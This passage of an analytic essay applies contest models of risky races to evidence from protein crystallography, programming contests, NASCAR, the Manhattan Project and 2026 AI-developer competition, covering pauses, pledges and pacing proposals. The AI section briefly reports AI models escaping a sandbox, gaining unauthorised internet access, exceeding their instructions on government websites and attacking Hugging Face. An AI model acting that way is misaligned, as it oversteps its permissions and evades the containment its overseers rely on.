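In the experiment, losers never suffer a setback. This rule matters most for players who are behind, because those who expect to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk. Even strong evidence that people play Unsafe when behind would therefore not show that they would do so when all players share the danger.

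Extending the setback to everyone would not be enough, because losers have few points to lose in a disaster. After nine rounds a loser keeps about 5 to 17 points, while the prize is worth 100. If a disaster wiped out both players' earnings from the race, the prize ratio would be about 6 or more, compared with 0.1 in most of the examples in the theory sections. To reach 0.1, each participant would need to have about 1,000 points (£20) at risk.

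The other experiments described so far each include either competition or the risk that one careless person harms everyone, but not both. In ordinary contests, people compete but cannot ruin one another. In the coordination experiments that Weber pooled, one careless person lowers everyone's earnings, but nobody wins a prize by being careless. Some of the team contests that Sheremeta surveys combine competition with a weakest link, since a team's strength depends on its least active member. But a careless member harms only their own team and helps the rival.

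An experiment could test the central disagreement between the models by keeping the race and changing who bears the setback. The probability that all players lose their money could depend on the most reckless player's choices, on the winner's choices, or on a separate draw for each player. Comparing small and large groups under each rule, with the same payoffs per round and a low prize ratio, would show whether people are more careful in larger groups when the danger is shared. When every player can cause the disaster, it would also show whether any extra caution offsets the risk added by having more players.

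## Field data from science, sport and innovation contests

Outside the laboratory, researchers can use ordinary contests to study whether rivalry makes people hurry, whether more rivals raise or lower effort, and whether larger prizes bring more danger. Careers and incomes are at stake in these contests, while experiments offer only a few pounds. But the harm is usually a flawed measurement, a weak piece of software or a wrecked car, and researchers cannot observe large numbers of contests that might ruin everyone in them. Field data are therefore better evidence about effort and haste than about how people treat a risk of shared ruin.

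### Haste in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two teams may study the same protein without knowing it. A team grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Journals require the team to deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when the X-ray data were collected and when the structure was deposited. Automatic checks score the detail of the data and the fit of the model, so a structure's quality can be measured separately from its importance. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

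In their model, a scientist who spends time m on a project expects a payoff of

e^(−rm)·v·Q(m)·[p·c_1 + (1 − p)·c_2],

where e is 2.718, r is the discount rate, v is the importance of the project and Q(m) is its quality, which rises with m. The chance of finishing first is p, and c_1 and c_2 are the credit for first and second place. More time improves the work but makes it likelier that a rival publishes first.

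A project's importance multiplies the whole payoff, so importance alone gives scientists no reason to hurry. They rush important projects only because a rival is more likely to be working on them. In Polborn's contest, a larger prize increases risk directly, because the loss from catastrophe does not grow in proportion to the prize.

Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each scientist expected, so they predicted each project's citations from facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citations, but projects with higher predictions were more likely to end in a race, meaning that a second team had deposited the same or a similar protein before the first team's structure became public. About 10 percent of projects at the 90th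 percentile of predicted citations ended in a race, compared with 6 percent at the 10th percentile.

The table compares projects at these two percentiles, using figures calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates. A typical project of low importance takes 1.8 years from X-ray data to deposit.

| Comparison | Time to deposit for important projects | Quality of important projects (standard deviations) |
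|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.4 months shorter | 0.67 lower |
| The same, allowing for the size of the protein | 2.3 months shorter | 0.61 lower |
| The same, within each lead scientist's projects | 1.5 months shorter (not significant) | 0.49 lower |
| Difference from structural genomics groups | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 lower |

The quality gap shrinks by only about a tenth after adjusting for protein size, a check made because important proteins might be harder to solve. Most of the gap also remains among projects led by the same person, so a preference for important topics among careless scientists could explain only part of it.

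The last row accounts for difficulties that size does not capture by using structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to fear being second. The quality of their structures still falls by 0.26 standard deviations with importance, either because important proteins are harder or because these groups also care a little about priority. In ordinary laboratories, quality falls by a further 0.39 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

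Structures that were in a race are hardly worse than others, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the threat of a race, and that recorded late-stage races are a poor measure of that threat. They therefore also compare human proteins with others, and find that human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race and about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. If competition explains the whole difference, raising the chance of a race from zero to 100% would lower quality by seven standard deviations. No project in the data undergoes such a change, but a figure this large suggests that human proteins may differ in other ways too, so the comparison with the genomics groups is more convincing.

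Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it planned to submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that probably nobody was. Those expecting a rival planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks overall, although the reduction was 5 to 10 percent for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found that competition also made people hurry in fields from ecology to optics. Random assignment makes these results strong evidence about what scientists say they would do, but some may not admit that they would cut corners.

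Later teams deposited better versions of many rushed structures, which recovered about three quarters of the lost quality but usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Most of the damage from haste could be repaired, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

### What the loser of a scientific race keeps

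Scientific races are far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which at least two teams deposited the same structure before any team's result became public. The teams had essentially finished their work by the time they deposited, and the order of publication was hard to predict, so comparing them gives a reasonable estimate of the value of coming first.

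The losing paper was only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but almost 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It received 21 percent fewer citations, or 44 percent of the two papers' total. Reputation also affected citations. When a little-known laboratory beat a well-known one, the winner received only 46 percent of the total.

Scientists overestimate the penalty for finishing second. In a survey, 822 structural biologists expected the losing paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, which would leave it with 29 percent of the two papers' combined citations. That implies a gap of 42 percent of the total, while the actual gap is 12 percent. The respondents also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the data. Some of the haste in the field may therefore come from mistaken beliefs,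 and Hill and Stein suggest that better information could ease the pressure.

These figures apply to teams that had finished their work, and losing earlier can do more harm. Top journals rarely accept a paper submitted after a rival has published the same result. Teams that lost between collecting their data and depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than those that lost later, partly because they broadened their projects. Scientists who lost a race also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work.

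### More entrants in software contests

The effect of the number of rivals is easier to isolate on TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. Groups of different sizes work on the same problem at the same time, each in its own contest. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed the whole range of scores, as well as the best one, in 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

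With more entrants, scores fell throughout the range, and high scores fell by more points than low ones. The ordinary contest model predicts this pattern if each programmer makes less effort. The result contrasts with the laboratory groups whose spending hardly changed with group size. However, the evidence on effort is indirect, because it is inferred from the quality of the solutions.

The best score held up better than the rest because every entrant adds another chance of an exceptional solution. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. Doubling the field from ten to 20 improves the winning score unless the mean falls by more than 0.33 standard deviations. Boudreau and colleagues found that the loss from lower effort and the gain from extra entrants were of comparable size. Lower effort mattered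 more for problems with an established method. Adding competitors raised the winning score for problems that combined several areas of knowledge, where the best approach was uncertain.

The distinction between the average and the extreme also matters for danger, because in a shared-threshold model the most reckless player sets the probability of catastrophe. Polborn's players all choose the same level in equilibrium, but real competitors make different judgements. Suppose that α = 1 and π = 0.1, and that each developer aims for the equilibrium risk, which is 2.3 percent in a field of two and 0.9 percent in a field of ten. If actual risks vary around these targets with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the highest risk averages 3.2 percent in both fields. The larger field is then no safer, even though each member aims for much less risk. This is only an illustration, since the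 TopCoder scores measure success in solving a problem, not recklessness.

The strongest competitors can also respond differently from the average. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 programmers in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. One possible reason, given in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that extra entrants raise the best rival score a top competitor can expect to face. If technology races work the same way, a larger field could discourage the laggards and make the leaders try harder. That would make the race more dangerous if the leaders are closest to the danger threshold.

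### Prizes and accidents in motor racing

Motor racing adds physical danger. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 44 drivers in 28 races of the 1990 season of NASCAR, an American stock-car series. They defined the prize spread as the average winnings of the top 20 finishers minus the average winnings of the rest. This spread ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000.

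They measured performance by multiplying a driver's finishing place by a factor that was larger in slower races, so a lower score was better. Comparing each driver's results across races, they found that an extra $1,000 of spread improved the score by 1.1 points, against an average score of 28. Each extra $1,000 improved the score by 4.8 points when the spread was below its average of $11,400, but made almost no difference above that.

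Drivers in the same race cannot all gain places, so most of the improvement in this measure must come from faster speeds in races with larger spreads. This is a problem because faster tracks may also offer larger prizes, and Becker and Huselid control for lap length but not for every other difference between tracks.

*Prize Structure and Performance* (Humphreys and Frick, 2019) provides stronger evidence from 1,114 NASCAR races between 1975 and 2009. Average speeds were higher when prizes were more unequal, after controlling for track length, number of entrants, year and week. The study also controls for the number of caution flags, which slow the field after incidents such as crashes, so its result concerns speed and not accidents.

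Becker and Huselid suspected that larger prize spreads would also lead drivers to take unnecessary risks, and they report that the spread affected driver safety. *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski, 2012) found more accidents in the Chase for the Cup, a playoff at the end of the NASCAR season, than in other races. In the races leading up to the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the number of points did. This suggests that drivers take risks to gain places, as the contest models assume.

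Once the playoff began, however, accidents increased among drivers in every ranking group. Lower-ranked drivers race alongside the title contenders but cannot win the title, so the prize alone cannot explain their increase in accidents. Reckless drivers may also have wrecked careful drivers' cars, in which case accident records do not show who took the risk. Differences between tracks late in the season may also have contributed.

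Motor racing resembles an independent-risk contest because any driver can cause a crash that harms others. But a crash usually removes only a few cars, and the other drivers can still win. So a driver who risks a collision for a better place has not shown that they would risk ruining every competitor.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, is a rare case in which competitors considered whether their work might endanger everyone. There is little historical evidence for Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million, which Polborn used in his example of a prize ratio.

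In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction sustained itself, it could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton. Richard Rhodes (1986) writes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

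The figure of three in a million comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton, who was recalling events from 17 years earlier.

The best-known technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946), contains no such probability. It compares the energy that a reaction in the air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even on the assumption that nitrogen was extremely reactive. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than the bombs then under consideration could reach. The report appeared a year after the first nuclear test, so the decision to go ahead with the test must have relied on earlier work.

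In 1976, Bethe rejected Compton's three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that ignition was impossible. Compton may have remembered a physical argument as a probability, or Buck may have misunderstood him. The number is too uncertain to support an estimate of the prize ratio.

The competitive pressure had also changed by the first test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered, so Compton's comparison with "the slavery of the Nazis" cannot explain the decision to carry out the test. The case shows that people in a race can recognise a shared danger and investigate it before they continue. It does not show how much risk they would have accepted, because the physicists responsible for the calculations believed they had ruled the danger out. A single case also cannot show how additional rivals would have affected the decision.

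The physicists' confidence turned out to be justified, but similar calculations could go wrong. In 1954, American weapons designers assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the energy they expected.

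## Observation: how AI developers have behaved in competition

AI developers resemble the contestants in the models more closely than racing drivers or structural biologists do, because they compete over a technology that they themselves say could endanger everyone. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It is less clear that only one developer can win, as the models assume.

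### Does the winner take all?

Leads in AI have been short. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed ahead in the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download for free, trail closed ones by about four months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

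Spending on AI models is more concentrated than their use. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Vercel is only one platform. Yeni Şafak also reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. If a model earns most of its money within six months, a four-month lead over free imitators is valuable. However, some of that revenue must come from existing customers who switched to Anthropic's newer models and might not have left for a rival without them.

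The contest models can also describe a divided market because, as Hirshleifer pointed out, a chance of winning can equally stand for a share of the prize. But dividing the market leaves the loser with something to lose in a catastrophe. If two firms care only about revenue and the winner gets everything, a catastrophe can take nothing more from the loser, and the prize ratio π has no upper limit. If the winner gets two thirds of the market and the loser one third, winning adds a third of the market and a catastrophe takes a third from the loser, so π is 1. With a split of 55 to 45, π is about 0.2.

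Fixed costs raise the ratio again. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of how its business does. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. For a company that could not pay such bills from second place, losing the contest without a disaster might be almost as bad as a disaster. The comparison with first-half revenue overstates the burden, though, because Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter.

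### Is there a finish line?

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that competition in AI has no finish line. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but they see no comparable event that would decide the winner in AI. They add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

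Rivals can also train their models on the leader's output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but they attribute those leads to factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy.

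If they are right, being first brings only a modest and temporary gain. The prize ratio and the decisiveness of the contest are both low, so companies have little reason to accept much danger.

The main reply is that AI could create a finish line by doing AI research. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, an early lead might grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson answer that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, that returns to research usually diminish, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader. Rivals would also catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

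The last part of this answer overlooks that the same lead in time can become a larger lead in capability. Suppose two companies follow the same path four months apart. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the leader is 16 times as capable for as long as both grow at that rate. The follower is still only four months behind, but the leader may be able to do things the follower cannot defend against. Arbel and Tokson accept that a state could win permanently by using a temporary advantage to disable its rival. They regard this as a war of domination rather than a race, but losing would still be a disaster for a rival that fears it.

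In the models, players respond to the prize they expect, even if it doesn't exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. A prospectus is partly a sales document, and Mowshowitz is a commentator, but a company that believed the race had a finish line would describe its business this way. Arbel and Tokson worry that such a belief can be self-fulfilling, because each side sees the other investing and concludes that the race is real.

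### Statements about slowing down

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every rival paused. Their remarks fit the models in which a firm stops only if others do. But a company might also say this to appear cautious if it expected nobody to accept the offer.

Amodei's later writing makes this evidence harder to interpret. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would not, Anthropic keeps developing AI partly for the value of progress itself, and not only from fear of rivals. Models with a prize of fixed size leave out that value.

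In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to the abilities of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic may also have concluded that the old pledge was badly designed or too burdensome. Either way, the change shows that a company can withdraw a written commitment when it becomes too hard to keep, so such commitments are only statements of intent until a company acts on them.

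By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter. In Fudan University's summary of the reasoning behind one such proposal, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, so laboratories in several countries should stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Such a condition is sensible if restraint needs a response from rivals, but Tech Trenches points out that it also means nobody will ever have to keep the promise.

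Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare for slowing down, which is a weaker demand than slowing down now. The letter fits the theory that restraint depends on monitoring. But most signatories are outside the contest and would not bear the commercial cost of slowing down, so the letter is poor evidence of what a competitor would accept.

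*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to take only the first step unilaterally. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would provide more time without companies losing their commercial advantage. This is consistent with the result that equal restraint leaves everyone's odds of winning unchanged. A company can also gain privately from rules that bind its rivals.

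Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give companies more hidden progress, which makes a slower pace harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

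Parts of the September plan have led to action. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei notes with approval, and both companies have given evaluators access. Mowshowitz writes that the evaluators have less access than employees do, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's quick agreement to admit evaluators shows that one company's commitment can prompt another to make one. However, this was the step that slows a company least, and both companies were under public pressure after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

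Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Besides the controls and audits described earlier, it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. The Accord sets no speed limit, so signing it counts as a statement rather than conduct. It fits the models of transparency if auditors' findings reach rivals, but the companies may equally have signed to please the president or to avoid stricter laws. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other five, so its signature reveals little about how rivals treat one another.

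### Pauses and shelved releases

Companies have also held back work without waiting for their rivals, so competition does not always drive everyone to the greatest possible recklessness.

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in the summer and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in late September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links the second pause to agents that exceeded their instructions on American government websites, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, links it to an internal model that gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with additional safeguards and now trains its most advanced models without live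 internet access, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but it stayed in the market. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to professional users by 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic's longest delay was to a model called Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company held it back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic then postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from capability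 work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

These pauses fit winner's risk and independent risk better than a shared threshold, under which a company that holds back alone protects nobody unless it is in the lead. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the risk depends on how carefully each developer works. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic's own business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. This is independent risk, although the damage would be commercial and Anthropic could survive it.

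A short pause also lowers a player's payoff very little in these models. In equilibrium, the benefit of taking slightly more risk equals the harm, so a player who takes slightly less loses almost nothing. In the winner's-risk contest with two players, α = 1 and π = 0.1, a player who cuts its risk by a tenth lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 47 percent, but its payoff falls only from 0.0043 to 0.0041. In Gan's simulation, finishing six weeks late lowers a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33 to 31 percent when three equal laboratories compete. Pauses of a few weeks are therefore compatible with a dangerous race, but a halt of a year or more that rivals did not match would be much harder to reconcile with one.

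The companies also had other reasons to act. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed failures in its own systems, at a time when politicians and experts were pressing developers to slow down. A company might stop to repair its equipment and limit its legal exposure even if it had no competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, but it told investors that the delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Better security reduces the chance that somebody will misuse a stolen model and also stops rivals from taking the company's most valuable asset. A firm that wants to stay ahead may consider that protection worth a six-week delay.

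Outsiders cannot check the delay either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay had not yet affected what it sold.

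So far there is little sign that one company's pause slows another. Anthropic disclosed its delay on 26 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 three weeks later. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI must have trained that model earlier. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay, so each company seems to have responded mainly to its own problems.

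Under its newest limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, although safety research may start at once. According to Tech Trenches, the company wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long. Contest theory predicts that competitors will accept a longer wait when it applies to everyone, because then no one falls behind by waiting. However, Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may have started with a short wait for practical reasons.

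### Why a worried company keeps going

A company may continue to race because it expects its rivals to be less careful. One of StanislavKrym's readers imagines a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds the technology itself and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If it is one of three companies with equal chances of winning, the overall risk is 33 percent if it stays in the race and 40 percent if it leaves. Under winner's risk, even a developer that cared only about safety would therefore continue. But every company can reason this way. If all three are equally dangerous and each believes it is the safe one, they all stay in and the risk is 40 percent. The effect is worse in Tan's model, where such confidence makes players deploy sooner.

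Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which careful practices attract employees and customers and other companies then copy them. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. If so, some kinds of caution raise a company's chance of winning, the reverse of what the contest models assume. The evidence is his own account of recruitment. The strategy works better for a company that is ahead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and that its standard of safety is still far too low.

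### Why the record cannot show the effect of more competitors

Even the number of competitors is uncertain. Alberto sees two companies at the frontier, Yeni Şafak compares three sellers of leading models, six companies signed the Accord, and open models are about four months behind. The right count depends on how far behind a developer can be and still win or cause a catastrophe, and the contest models differ on that too.

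The number of companies also tends to change along with other things that affect risk. A more valuable prize attracts more companies and gives each of them a reason to take more risk, so a crowded field could be more dangerous even if crowding itself added no danger. In 2026 the technology also changed. Amodei writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Companies also faced new incidents, political pressure and, in Anthropic's case, a share sale. Any of these could have changed how much risk they took.

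The models predict the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. No catastrophe has occurred, but a year without one is likely whether the annual risk is 2 or 6 percent, which are roughly the risks that the shared-threshold and winner's-risk models predict for three competitors at α = 1 and π = 0.1. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure of this risk because it also depends on how hard companies look for incidents and how much they disclose.

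Better evidence would require the number of competitors to change for a reason unrelated to the danger or the prize, such as a court ruling on a merger. Researchers would also need records of how long the remaining companies tested their models before and after the change. Structural biologists leave comparable records in a public archive, but AI developers keep most of theirs private.
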